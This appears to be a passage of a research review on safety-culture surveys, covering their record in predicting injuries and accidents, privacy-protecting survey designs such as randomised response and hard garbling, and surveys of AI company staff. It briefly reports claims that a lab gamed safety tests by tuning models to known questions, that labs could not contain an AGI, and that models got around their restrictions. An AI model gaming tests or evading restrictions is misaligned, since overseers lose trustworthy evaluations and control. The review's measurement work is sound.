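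Workers' perception of management's commitment to safety predicted later injuries better than the other dimensions of safety climate, with a correlation of −0.30. It was the only dimension for which the likely range of true correlations across workplaces excluded zero. For overall climate measured before the injuries, that range was −0.65 to 0.18, so in some workplaces a good score may not predict fewer injuries.

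### Personal safety and process safety

Nearly all of this evidence concerns personal safety, which means preventing everyday injuries such as falls, cuts and strained backs. Process safety means preventing rare, large accidents in a technical system, such as a refinery explosion. These accidents have different causes from everyday injuries. Gloves and handrails reduce injuries but do nothing about a corroded pipe or an alarm that operators have learned to ignore. On the day the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010, visiting managers were on board to mark seven years without an injury serious enough to make a worker miss a day's work.

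Payne and colleagues tested whether a climate survey could predict process safety incidents. At 62 sites where a chemical manufacturer handled hazardous substances, 7,728 employees answered 12 items about process safety in 2007. Some of the items came from a questionnaire used at BP's American refineries after the Texas City explosion. The researchers averaged the answers for each site and correlated the averages with the sites' spills, fires, explosions and property damage in the year before the survey and the year after.

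The best predictor was the item about housekeeping. Sites whose staff agreed that they kept the place in good order had fewer minor fires and explosions in the following year (a correlation of −0.44) and fewer of the more serious spills and releases (−0.42). The item "Health and safety issues or problems are promptly corrected in my work area" also predicted both (−0.34 and −0.29). Payne and colleagues suggest that an ordinary worker may not know whether the machinery is in good repair but can see at a glance whether anyone looks after the site.

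By contrast, the item on whether operators had the authority to act when a safety device failed, including by shutting down equipment, was not related to any type of incident. Payne and colleagues think that items like this one may have failed to predict incidents because nearly everyone at this well-run company agreed with them, so the answers varied little. That explanation does not fit the authority item, because its site averages varied more than those for housekeeping. Perhaps staff were reporting a formal right that everybody knew about but few had used.

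These results need some discounting. Twelve items, three types of incident, four levels of severity and two periods make 288 correlations. About 14 of these would pass the usual significance test by chance, and 15 did. The 15 do not look like pure chance, since all are negative and nine involve the housekeeping item. But those nine are not independent, because the outcomes overlap and a fire that damages property counts twice. Ten of the 15 also concern incidents that happened before staff filled in the survey.

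The study also doesn't cover the severe accidents that process safety mainly aims to prevent. Payne and colleagues had to leave out the company's most serious category, which included property damage above $150,000, because such accidents were so rare. Whether small fires and catastrophes have the same causes is an engineering question that can't be answered from correlations with small fires.

### Surveys taken shortly before an accident

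A few organisations happened to survey their staff not long before a serious accident. Researchers can compare those surveys with what investigators later found about the same workplaces.

The safety researcher Stian Antonsen was the first to compare the results of a safety culture survey with the findings of later accident investigations. Staff on Snorre Alpha, a Norwegian oil and gas installation, took the survey in 2003, and a gas blowout there in 2004 led to two investigations. According to Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues, the survey mispredicted the investigators' findings so badly that the two descriptions were inversely related. Antonsen concluded that such surveys have limited predictive value. Some of the mismatch could reflect real change in the roughly one year between the survey and the blowout, although a culture is supposed to change slowly.

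The gap between survey and accident was much shorter at the Dutch helicopter squadron. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues ran their survey in September 2013, and 31 of the squadron's 76 members replied. In October, one of its crews was parking after a training mission. The crew judged that the spot a ground marshaller had indicated was too tight and carried on without the marshaller's help. During a wide turn, the rotor blades struck a light post. The copilot had seen the post but did not mention it, because it seemed far enough away.

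The researchers assigned the investigators' findings to the rungs of their ladder and compared the results with the survey. On most topics, the squadron's rating of itself was higher than the rating based on the investigation. For example, 73% had said in the survey that watching one another for stress and fatigue was a regular part of the job, but the investigators described a crew distracted by an irritated marshaller, a flapping tent and a group of bystanders. The two ratings roughly agreed on empowerment, since 87% had said that every employee could make their own judgement about safety and act on it, and the crew had done so. But the researchers counted this freedom among the causes of the accident. They concluded that the survey "inversely predicts the safety outcome".

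One accident is too little evidence for that conclusion. The conclusion also depends on how the researchers matched findings to maturity levels, and some of the matches are strained. For example, they treated a statement that the air force must comply with military aviation requirements as evidence of how the squadron regarded rule-breaking, though it describes an obligation, not how anyone behaved. Investigators also look for what went wrong, so almost any crew would seem less mature in an accident report than in its own survey.

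The survey also contained one accurate warning. When asked what follows a safety report, 39% of respondents chose the bottom rung, "Nothing changes after a safety report has been written", more than chose any other answer. The investigators noted that another helicopter had hit a container while taxiing three years earlier. An assessor who looked only at the squadron's generally high placing on the ladder would have missed the warning.

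Reviewers hired by Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon, visited the rig in March 2010 to assess its safety culture, about five weeks before the blowout that killed 11 workers. According to the national commission that investigated the disaster, they judged the rig relatively strong in many core aspects of safety management. Yet 46% of the crew members surveyed believed that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The review covered only four rigs, too few to show whether 46% was unusual.

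All three comparisons exist because an accident happened, and this limits what they can prove. Suppose 80 of 100 installations score well and have a 2% chance of a serious accident each year, while the other 20 score badly and have a 4% chance. On average, the good scorers would have 1.6 serious accidents a year in total and the bad scorers 0.8. Two thirds of the accidents would then follow a good score, even though the score helps predict risk. To find out whether a score is useful, researchers also need scores from installations that had no accident.

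Defenders of questionnaires can cite the meta-analyses, which do include such workplaces. Across hundreds of groups, better climate scores went with fewer injuries, even where injury figures came from official records and where the survey came first. The three serious failures of prediction don't disprove that pattern, but they involved two blowouts and a wrecked rotor, while the pattern concerns common injuries. A climate score may therefore help predict the ordinary injury rate but be of very little use in predicting the rare accidents that outsiders most want to foresee. Even defenders should accept that a high score is a poor reason to stop looking for problems.

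### What carries over to AI companies

Staff at AI companies face few of the injuries that this research counted. The harms that matter at these companies would fall mainly on outsiders, for example if a company released a model that helped someone build a weapon. Such harms resemble process accidents, for which the evidence is weakest. NOSACQ-50's record in factories therefore does not show that it will work at an AI company.

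Some questionnaire items are still worth borrowing, especially those about trade-offs. Staff in any industry can see what managers do when safety takes time or money, and perceived management commitment was the most dependable predictor of injuries. An AI company might ask staff whether they agree with the statement "When a safety test threatens a launch date, the launch date moves". This is harder to agree with out of politeness than "Leaders here care about safety", because respondents who have seen earlier launches can compare the statement with what happened.

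Items about speaking up have a more mixed record. In the meta-analysis by Beus and colleagues, perceptions of safety reporting correlated with later injuries at −0.30, as strongly as management commitment did, though this came from only three samples. Safety communication correlated positively with injuries, at 0.19, when a negative correlation was expected, but the estimate is too uncertain to mean much. These results and the failure of the authority item at the chemical manufacturer suggest asking what happened the last time somebody raised a problem, rather than whether people are free to raise one. The squadron's most accurate answer was of this kind.

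The success of the housekeeping item is a reason to ask about dull, concrete matters as well. At an AI company, these might be the number of unreviewed monitoring alerts or test failures that stay open after a launch. No study has shown that such items predict anything in AI, but staff can see these problems directly and may feel less need to defend their employer over them.

Designers should leave out items about how dangerous the work is. Many people at AI companies hold strong opinions about the technology, and someone who fears advanced AI will call the work risky even at a very careful company. Such items would mainly measure opinions about AI, much as a drilling crew's answers partly measure the hazards of drilling. A company would also score worse for hiring worriers, who may be the people most likely to notice a problem.

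Any new questionnaire would need its own test against outcomes. There are too few AI companies to compare with one another, but Payne and colleagues compared sites within a single company, and an AI company could do the same with its teams, using incidents such as skipped tests, security lapses or models that got around their restrictions. If the true correlation were −0.24, as for injuries, a study of 62 teams would have slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting it, and an 80% chance would require more than 130 teams. Incidents would also be harder to assign. A fire at a chemical plant can be counted against that plant, but a dozen teams may have worked on one faulty model, which makes it difficult to decide whose climate score the incident should count against.

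Researchers would also need access to the survey answers and the incident records. The nuclear industry has bodies that can arrange this. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) is a study of American nuclear plants by two researchers at the federal regulator and one at the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry set up to oversee its own safety. An AI company has both sets of data about itself and could run the test alone, but outsiders would then have to trust its report of the result.

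## Survey designs that make honest answers safer

A promise of anonymity protects staff only if they believe it, and in a small team they may have good reason not to. Some survey designs protect staff in a different way, by adding randomness to the answers. A leaked form then proves little about the person who filled it in, but researchers who know how much randomness was added can still estimate the total across all staff. The randomness makes that estimate less precise, so a design that suits a company of 3,000 may be useless in a team of 50.

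The examples below all use the same invented case. In the past year, 30% of a company's staff have seen colleagues cut a safety test short to meet a deadline, and some of those who saw it would rather not say so.

### Randomised response

Warner (1965), in *Randomized Response*, proposed giving each respondent a spinner. An employee would spin it in private. With probability p it would point to the statement "I have seen a test cut short", and otherwise to "I have not seen a test cut short". The employee would say "yes" if the statement was true and "no" if it was false, without revealing which statement came up.

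A "yes" can come from someone who has seen a test cut short and drew the first statement, or from someone who has not and drew the second. If π is the true share who have seen one, the expected share of "yes" answers, λ, is

λ = π × p + (1 − π) × (1 − p)

Rearranging this gives the estimate:

π = (λ − (1 − p)) ÷ (2p − 1)

With n respondents, its variance is

variance = λ × (1 − λ) ÷ (n × (2p − 1)²)

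Suppose 200 employees answer, p is 0.75, and 80 of them, or 40%, say "yes". The formula gives an estimate of (0.40 − 0.25) ÷ 0.5, or 30%. The standard error, the square root of the variance, is about 6.9 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for a direct question that everyone answered honestly. The 95% margin of error is therefore about 14 points either way, instead of about 6.

In return, a manager who sees one employee's "yes" learns fairly little. The chance that this employee has seen a test cut short rises from 30% to 56%, and after a "no" it falls to 12.5%. Setting p closer to 0.5 would protect people better, but at exactly 0.5 the answers carry no information. Warner describes p as dividing the burden between respondent and interviewer, since the interviewer has to question more people when each respondent gives away less.

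Randomised response is worth the extra noise only if a direct question would be badly biased. With 200 respondents and p at 0.75, it gives a smaller overall error only when the direct question is biased by more than about 6 points. List experiments have found that exaggeration biases answers by 12 points on average, which would be enough to justify the switch, but the 3.5 points typical of concealment would not be.

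This calculation assumes that people follow the instructions. Many later surveys use a simpler variant called forced response. The employee rolls a die, says "yes" on a 1 or 2 regardless of the truth, and answers honestly on any other number. In the example, 53% should say "yes". But an employee who has seen nothing may dislike saying "yes" because of a die roll. If half of the people who roll a 1 or 2 say "no" instead, only 37% say "yes", and the researchers' estimate drops from 30% to 5%.

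Experiments suggest that this reluctance is common. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2018), in *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth*, ran nine experiments and found that respondents worried that innocent answers would look like admissions. This worry could make the technique's estimates lower and less accurate than those from direct questions. Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, asked 6,505 online workers whether they had cheated in dice games, and had an unusually good check on the answers because they knew who had cheated. Neither forced response nor a related variant reduced misreporting compared with a plain question. However, a well-known meta-analysis cited in *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research* (Höglinger and Diekmann, 2017) concluded that randomised response does produce more valid data.

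If a company repeats its survey every quarter, frightened employees may learn to say "no" whatever the die shows. The remaining "yes" answers would then come mostly from people with something to report, making a "yes" nearly as incriminating as on an ordinary form. In *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (2019), Chassang and Zehnder concluded from theory and laboratory experiments that organisations cannot use randomised response systematically. The published version (2024) reports that the method nevertheless worked better in the laboratory than the theory predicts.

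### List experiments

List experiments, which produced those bias estimates of 3.5 and 12 points, don't need dice or a spinner. Staff would each get a list of, say, four harmless statements and count how many are true of them. For a random half of staff, the list would also include the statement about the cut test.

Blair and colleagues illustrate the method with a survey of 1,927 Kenyans after the 2007 election. The harmless statements concerned ordinary campaign events, such as seeing posters nearby. Respondents who saw only these statements said that 1.73 of them applied, on average. A second group, whose list added a statement about voting for someone because of a gift of money, averaged 1.96, which implies that about 23% had done so. Far fewer admitted it when asked directly. For a third group, the added statement was only about receiving money, and the list and the direct question gave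 similar results, apparently because voters were willing to admit taking money but not being swayed by it.

The protection fails for anyone to whom every statement applies, since a count of five out of five gives the answer away. Designers therefore include at least one harmless statement that is rarely true and one that nearly always is. They also try to choose statements that seldom go together, because the noise comes mainly from variation in the harmless counts:

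variance = (π × (1 − π) + 4 × variance of the harmless count + 4 × covariance) ÷ (N − 1)

The covariance is between the harmless count and the sensitive answer, and N is the total number of respondents in both halves. With the average values Blair and colleagues found in past studies (0.75 for the variance and 0.025 for the covariance), a survey of 200 employees has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. An estimate of 30% would then be compatible with true rates from about 5% to 55%. Researchers can halve the estimate's variance by giving everyone two lists and adding the sensitive statement to one of them at random, reducing the standard error to about 9 points.

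Even large surveys gain little from list experiments. According to the *Errata* to the study, a list experiment on 1,000 people is more accurate than a direct question only if the direct question is biased by more than 5.6 percentage points. With 2,000 people, the threshold is 3.9 points. Comparing groups is harder still, since a list experiment on 2,000 employees could reliably detect a difference between, for example, engineers and safety researchers only if it exceeded 20 points.

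### The crosswise model and its false positives

The crosswise model protects the answer to a sensitive question by pairing it with a harmless one. An employee considers "Have you seen a safety test cut short?" together with "Was your mother born in January or February?" and reports only whether the two answers are the same or different. Warner's formulas apply unchanged, with λ as the share who answer "same" and p as the share of mothers born in those two months, about 16%. For 200 employees the standard error is 5.0 points, smaller than with the spinner, but the protection is weaker because answering "different" raises the chance that the employee has seen a test cut short to 69%. Some surveys use the respondent's house number for the harmless question, which is a poor choice at work because the employer has it on file.

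The crosswise model can overstate how common something is. For several years it looked like the best of these techniques because it regularly produced higher figures for embarrassing behaviour than direct questions did, and researchers took higher figures as a sign of more honest answers. Höglinger and Diekmann tested that assumption by asking a German online panel about things that almost none of its members could have experienced. When asked directly, none of 548 respondents said they had received a donated organ, and two of 547 said they had suffered from Chagas disease, a tropical infection. The crosswise model's estimates were 8% and 5%.

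Careless answering can produce such false positives. Somebody who clicks at random is equally likely to choose "same" or "different", which pulls the estimate towards 50%. If r is the share who answer at random,

expected estimate = (1 − r) × π + r × 0.5

If 10% of employees answer a yes-or-no question at random, a true "yes" share of 30% appears as 32%, which hardly matters. But a true share of zero appears as 5%, so a company that asked whether staff had seen anyone falsify a safety test could end up investigating something that never happened.

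Wolter and Diekmann (2021), in *False Positives and the “More-Is-Better” Assumption in Sensitive Question Research*, repeated the test on 2,607 students in Germany and 3,203 members of a Swiss online panel. The crosswise estimates averaged 10.7% across three items that should have come out at zero. In the Swiss survey, 58% of those assigned to the crosswise model spent less than 30 seconds on its instructions. Answers to the harmless questions also differed from what the researchers expected. They had expected 84.5% of Swiss respondents' mothers to have a house number beginning with a digit from 1 to 6, but only 65% of respondents said so. When they used the measured shares instead of the expected ones, the false positives were no longer statistically significant among the students but still were in the Swiss panel.

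List experiments did better in the same two surveys. Their average estimate for the three items did not differ significantly from zero, although the estimate for one item was 9.6% in the Swiss panel. Wolter and Diekmann also cite a list experiment that estimated that 12% of respondents had received a dinner invitation from the prime minister of Singapore.

The crosswise model still has defenders. Hoffmann, Meisters and Musch (2021), in *Nothing but the truth?*, asked 1,946 students about a sensitive driving habit and told some of them to make themselves look good. The instruction badly distorted the direct answers but did not affect the crosswise estimates. Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch (2022), in *More than random responding*, argue that random clicking does not fully explain the model's higher figures. Schnell and Thomas, in *A Meta-analysis of Studies on the Performance of the Crosswise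 Model*, found that crosswise estimates differed from direct ones by an average of 4.88 percentage points across 141 items. If 10% of respondents clicked at random, the difference would be about that large even for something that never happens, so the average cannot settle the dispute.

An AI company can at least measure a survey's false positives by including an item that cannot be true of anyone, such as having visited an office the company does not have. If the results suggest that 6% of staff have visited it, an estimate that 6% have falsified tests is no cause for alarm.

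### Hard garbling

In randomised response, respondents control the chance element and can ignore it, whereas in hard garbling the survey system applies it for them. The system records a complaint whenever someone reports a problem, and sometimes when they report no problem. Anyone who later appears in the data as a complainant can plausibly say that the system added the complaint.

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tried this at a garment manufacturer in Bangladesh. A university institute interviewed 2,245 workers from two factories by phone, outside working hours, and asked whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harmed or sexually harassed them in the past year. A random part of the sample answered directly. For the rest, the system changed one "no" in five to a "yes". The interviewers explained this to those workers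 before asking the questions, and told them that anyone who said "yes" would not be the only one.

| Type of harassment | Reported under direct questioning | Increase with hard garbling | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points | 45% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 points | 290% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 points | 271% |

These figures describe what workers meant to report, after correction for the switched answers. If g is the switching rate, the correction is

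estimated share = (recorded share − g) ÷ (1 − g)

Two other measures, making friendly small talk before the questions and leaving out the names of the worker's team and supervisor, had no clear effect on their own. A typical employer might be more likely to try these first.

Garbling gave workers considerable protection. Across all the garbled interviews, an estimated 5.7% of workers reported physical harassment, and one "no" in five was switched to "yes", so fewer than a quarter of the recorded complaints came from workers who meant to complain. The company could still learn about its teams because the researchers also worked out how to correct team-level figures. They estimated that 72% of teams had at least one worker who reported threats, but only about one in six of those teams had two or more. Dismissing a few bad supervisors would therefore not have solved the problem, and a rule requiring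 a second complainant would have missed most cases.

Higher figures are not necessarily more accurate here either, because nobody had an independent record of the harassment. Boudreau and colleagues found that 8.8% of workers in the garbled group got at least one question about the procedure wrong. When they counted all of these workers as having reported nothing, the increases shrank to between 3.6 and 3.8 points. The groups did not differ on another sensitive question that everyone answered directly, so garbling had apparently not made workers more willing to complain about everything. *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* also found that hard garbling worked better than direct questions in the laboratory, though a few false accusations slightly distorted the measured effect.

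It is unclear from the experiment how much of the effect came from the switching and how much from the interviewers' reassuring description of it. The researchers suggest comparing the method with one that uses the same script but switches only one answer in a hundred. Workers also had to trust the institute, because the interviewer heard their real answer. The researchers discarded all 101 interviews conducted by one interviewer who did not follow the procedure for entering answers.

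An AI company would face two more difficulties. First, garbling protects only the answer that the designers expect people to hide. In a product team, that is probably "yes, I saw a test cut short". In a safety team where colleagues regard contentment as naive, "no" may be the awkward answer, and it is unprotected because a recorded "no" is always genuine. Second, repeating the survey can expose people. Suppose the system makes a new random choice each quarter of whose answers to switch, and somebody obtains a year of records that link each person's answers. An employee who never complained has only a 0.16% chance of showing four complaints in a row, so four recorded complaints would be close to proof that the employee had complained at least once. Switching the same people every time would avoid this, provided that the question stays the same.

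### Paying for surprising answers

The Bayesian truth serum tries to make honesty pay. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, designed it for opinions that nobody can check. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer then earns a score according to how much more common it is than people predicted:

score = log(actual share ÷ average predicted share)

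The average is a geometric mean, and a second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

Suppose 30% of staff say they have seen a test cut short, but staff predicted 20% on average. With natural logarithms, those who said "yes" score log(0.30 ÷ 0.20), or +0.41, and those who said "no" score log(0.70 ÷ 0.80), or −0.13. The minority scores higher, though it would have earned less under a scheme that paid people for agreeing with the majority.

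Respondents do best by answering honestly because they treat their own experience as evidence about others. An engineer who has seen a test cut short will suspect that it happens often and predict a higher share of "yes" answers than a colleague who has seen nothing. The engineer should therefore expect the average prediction to be too low, so "yes" is the answer most likely to be more common than predicted. The same reasoning leads the colleague to say "no".

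Prelec showed that under certain conditions truthful answers maximise a respondent's expected score, even for someone who believes that few others agree. The proof assumes that the group is very large, that everyone else answers honestly, and that all members start with the same assumptions about how opinions are distributed and update them rationally based on their own opinion. If most witnesses keep quiet, so that only 5% say "yes" when the prediction was 20%, the few honest ones score −1.39. The scheme can therefore penalise honest answers at companies where few people give them.

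*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* tested the method with questionnaires that asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented. The scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise these, and paying participants by their score made them more truthful. This is good evidence that the method reduces idle boasting, but the participants did not risk their careers by answering honestly. A payment of $50 would hardly offset an employee's fear of losing their job. Whoever pays must also know how each person answered, so an outside body would have to do the scoring.

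### Plainer questions

Questions that give people less to be embarrassed about reduce some of the bias. The Kenyan voters concealed their motives but not the payments, which is another reason to ask about events, such as whether a safety test changed the last launch date. Answers about events are also easier to check against records, but they cover only what people could see, so new staff can report very little.

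Asking about colleagues lets people report a problem without admitting any part in it, and it can produce much higher figures. In an earlier survey of Bangladeshi garment workers, which Boudreau and colleagues reanalysed, 20% said they had witnessed physical harassment, but only 1% said they had experienced it. For sexual harassment, the figures were 11% and 0%. Witness figures can overstate how many people were harassed, because a whole production line may witness a single assault. If forty employees at an AI company report a shortened test, there may have been forty such tests or one that they all knew about. Asking which launch it was would help distinguish these cases, but would weaken anonymity somewhat. Witnesses may also fear retaliation as much as victims do, and they have less to gain by speaking.

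Forced trade-off questions remove the obviously correct answer. A survey might ask what the company did the last time a project fell behind: delay the launch, drop features, cut back safety tests or have people work weekends. None of these is flattering, so an employee who wants to protect the company has no option that makes it look good. The answers show only relative priorities, though. A company that cuts back safety tests less often than it has people work weekends may still cut them back too often.

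In a vignette question, employees read about an invented situation and predict what would happen. For example, testers find a possible fault two weeks before a launch, and employees say whether the leadership would postpone the launch. Half of the employees, chosen at random, also read that a competitor is about to release a similar model. If 70% expect a delay in the first version and 45% in the second, the 25-point difference suggests that staff think competition makes the leadership less likely to delay. Flattery of the leadership does not affect this difference if it raises both percentages equally. The standard error of the difference is about 7 points with 200 employees and 14 with 50. The answers are still predictions by people who may never have watched the leadership make such a decision.

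An outside body can also collect the answers. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders who want to raise concerns, has done this with AI staff. Of the methods here, only this one keeps the raw forms away from management. It works well with hard garbling, which depends on staff believing that answers really are switched. The garment manufacturer received only aggregated results, and interviewers asked workers to choose a time when they could talk in private. An AI company that ran the same survey through its own personnel software would need far more trust from its staff.

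### A team of fifty or a whole company

If everyone in a team of 50 answers a direct question honestly, the result has no sampling error. Warner's spinner would still add noise, because the variance of his estimate is the sum of a part due to sampling and a part due to the device. Hard garbling can avoid most of its own noise by fixing the number of switches in advance. Boudreau and colleagues did this by choosing two in every ten respondents beforehand instead of leaving each switch to chance. They acknowledge that this gives slightly less protection if the data leak.

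The table compares the designs when 30% of employees have seen a test cut short. Hard garbling uses a switching rate of one in five, fixed in advance. The last column gives the chance that an employee whose leaked record shows the more incriminating answer has really seen a test cut short.

| Design | Standard error, 200 people sampled from a large staff | Standard error, all 50 members of a team | What a leaked answer reveals |
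|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question, answered honestly | 3.2 points | 0 | 100% |
| Hard garbling | 3.6 points | 3.3 points | 68% |
| Crosswise model | 5.0 points | 7.7 points | 69% |
| Randomised response, p = 0.75 | 6.9 points | 12.2 points | 56% |
| List experiment | 12.9 points | 26.0 points | depends on the count; 100% if all items apply |

Hard garbling is the only one of the four protected designs that suits the small team. With an error of 3.3 points, its estimate is usually within three people of the truth. Raising the switching rate to one in three would protect respondents as well as the spinner does, and the error would still be only about 5 points. A safety team could reasonably combine it with a few questions about recent events and an outside collector. Randomised response and the crosswise model need several hundred people, and a list experiment needs a thousand or more, which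 means surveying a whole company. The truth serum also suits large groups, although later researchers have devised versions for small ones.

No survey design can record the answers of people who do not take part, so a low response rate limits these surveys as much as any other survey. Better protection might persuade more people to reply, but the factory experiment could not test this because workers agreed to take part before they knew which version they would get.

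These techniques also do not change what people sincerely believe. Blair and colleagues note that a list experiment cannot hide an answer from the respondent, and the same is true of a spinner or a garbled record.

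## Surveys of people who work at AI companies

Most surveys that have reached employees of AI companies collected their opinions rather than accounts of what happens where they work. Recruitment methods also differed greatly. An expert whom researchers personally invite will probably answer differently from an employee who responds to a whistleblower organisation's appeal, even if both work for the same company.

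### What experts say companies should do

In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked experts which safety practices AI companies should adopt. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. In April 2023, the researchers, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, emailed 92 people chosen for their knowledge of AGI safety and governance. These people worked at AI companies, universities, civil society groups and a few other organisations. Fifty-one replied, and the researchers kept their responses separate from their names. Each respondent rated up to 50 proposed practices on a scale from −2 ("strongly disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree").

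On average, the experts agreed with all 50 practices. The mean rating was 1.39, and only 4.5% of the ratings expressed disagreement. Ninety-eight percent of respondents agreed with each of several practices, including risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities and outside audits.

The missing replies do not undermine this result. If 50 of 51 respondents support a practice, then 54% of the people invited support it even if all 41 who did not reply oppose it.

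The result nevertheless reveals little about safety culture, partly because of a ceiling effect, in which so many answers are at the top of a scale that it can no longer separate people who differ. The item on risk assessments before release averaged 1.9 out of a possible 2, so no group could have scored more than 0.1 higher. If the staff of a careful company and a careless one both averaged 1.9, the item could not distinguish the two companies.

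The word "should" causes a separate problem, which a longer scale would not fix. An engineer whose company never commissions outside audits can strongly agree that companies should commission them. The engineer may regret the omission, or may just find it easy to agree. Schuett and colleagues wanted to identify practices with broad support, not to measure conduct, and they suggest that companies compare their own practices with the list.

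Employees of AI companies were the most enthusiastic group, with a mean rating of 1.54, compared with 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 in academia. The gaps between company staff and each of the other two groups were statistically significant when all ratings were pooled, but no single practice showed a significant difference. The pooled test treated each rating as a separate observation, so one agreeable person could count up to 50 times, which makes the gaps look more certain than they are.

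Company staff may really care more about these practices, or they may have wanted their employers to look responsible. Another possible explanation is that Schuett and colleagues took some of the 50 practices from what companies were already doing or had said they would do, so staff were partly endorsing their own employers' policies. The researchers also picked people who knew about safety and governance, so the company staff in the sample may not have resembled the engineers who build and sell products.

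The experts were more divided on practices that would require a company to give up some secrecy or speed. Telling other companies about a planned model averaged only 0.4, avoiding sudden jumps in capability 0.6, and letting companies scrutinise one another 0.7. A careful workforce could score higher than a careless one on items like these. Questions about events, such as whether the company finished its dangerous-capability tests before its last major release, would be better still.

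### What staff tell interviewers

The US State Department commissioned a report on the national security risks of advanced AI from Gladstone AI, which interviewed more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) describes concerns that some of them disclosed. One said that their lab had what the report calls a "lax approach to safety" because it did not want to slow down. Another worried that their lab could not contain an AGI, even though the lab thought it might build one soon. An expert with direct knowledge of one lab judged that the lab was gaming safety tests, which a company can do by adjusting a model to pass questions the company knows in advance.

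These accounts concern conduct, so they are more relevant to safety culture than agreement with a list of good practices. But they do not show how common the concerns were. Perrigo does not report how many of the 200 experts worked at AI companies, and people with worries had more reason to talk. Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, described the project as a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their organisations were on course to avoid catastrophe. Gladstone withheld the names of the individuals and their employers. This protected the sources, but readers cannot use the accounts to compare companies, and no company can respond to them.

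Suppose an interviewer speaks to 20 randomly chosen employees at each of two companies. At the careful company, 5% of staff have serious concerns about safety, and at the careless one, 30% do. The chance of hearing at least one serious concern is 64% at the careful company and more than 99% at the careless one. Hearing one therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.64, which would move someone from even odds to a 39% probability that the company is the careful one. A report that quotes only the worried employees leaves out how many there were, which would be much better evidence because the interviewer should expect about one at the careful company and six at the careless one.

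Harris also told Perrigo that the people who follow the risks most closely are often the most concerned. They may know things their colleagues do not, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to choose jobs that involve following its risks. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to survey the same people about their concerns before and after they took such jobs.

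Interviews can also explain why staff who endorse good practices do not follow them. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) describes a doctoral researcher's interviews with AI and software engineers in technology, finance, chipmaking and research. The engineers could readily identify risks and describe safeguards they wanted, but many lacked the authority or support to introduce them. The researchers call this "ethical awareness without ethical agency". The engineers mentioned deadlines, box-ticking procedures and rewards for speed over rigour. An engineer in this position could truthfully agree with every practice on Schuett and colleagues' list while working for a company that follows few of them. The interviews do not show how often this happens at the companies building the most capable models, and the researchers plan to test their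 findings with a larger survey of engineers.

### An anonymous survey for insiders

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has tried to survey insiders without going through their employers. It developed its questionnaire with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. Any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta may take part. The core survey takes five minutes and an optional second part takes ten. The questions cover what concerns staff could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and which channels staff can use to disclose them. In June 2026 AIWI still planned to publish a report and had not posted results with the survey.

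An anonymous survey has to keep out pranksters and people with a grudge without finding out who anyone is. AIWI uses four checks:

- It recruits through particular channels, which gives a first indication of where a respondent works.
- It looks for suspicious patterns in how people move through the form and complete it.
- It asks trivial questions that only somebody working inside these organisations should be able to answer.
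- It removes responses that contradict themselves in ways that suggest bad faith.

These checks should stop casual impostors, but a recent ex-employee could probably pass all four. A few impostors can distort a small survey. If 90 employees respond and 18 of them (20%) fear retaliation, ten outsiders who get through and all claim to fear it would raise the reported figure to 28%. AIWI could reduce this risk by asking for a company email address, but that would frighten away some of the people it most wants to hear from.

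AIWI tells respondents that it does not track IP addresses, that every question is optional, and that they need not name their employer. It also promises not to collect metadata, but says in the same explanation that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. This probably refers to timing and clicks rather than anything that identifies a person, but a nervous employee might notice the inconsistency and close the form.

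The survey handles loyalty more cleverly. AIWI says that it does not compare or rank companies, so respondents cannot help or hurt their employer by making it look better or worse. If they believe this, they have less reason to protect their company or punish it. But it also means that outsiders cannot use the results to tell which company has the better safety culture. The results would probably overstate concern across the industry too, since outside surveys tend to attract doubters. The reasons people give for staying silent would be more useful, because a company can remove a barrier to speaking up without knowing exactly how many employees face it.

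### The claim that 82% of AI workers stay silent

A much more dramatic figure appeared in October 2026 under the headline "Study: 82% of AI Workers Stay Quiet on Safety", from a survey by Movchan, a public relations agency. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% of respondents had stayed quiet about a "safety, capability, or accuracy" concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky, and 54% said this had happened more than once. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing equity.

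The question does not support the headline because it covers more than safety. Someone who kept quiet about an inflated sales claim (a capability concern) or a wrong number on a slide (an accuracy concern) would count towards the 82%, as would someone who kept quiet about a dangerous model. The share who stayed silent about safety could be much lower.

The figure is also not evidence about safety culture at OpenAI, Anthropic or their competitors unless the respondents worked at such companies. Mousicos introduces it without saying how many people answered, how Movchan found them or who counted as an "AI worker". The term could cover anyone from a researcher training the largest models to a developer adding a chatbot to a shopping site.

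Asking whether something has ever happened also produces high figures even when it is rare. Suppose that every worker has a 5% chance each month of keeping quiet about a concern in a meeting. After three years, 84% will have done it at least once and 54% more than once, which is very close to what Movchan reported. The same percentages could come from a workplace where some people stay silent every week and others always speak up. Asking only about safety concerns in the past month would help distinguish the two.

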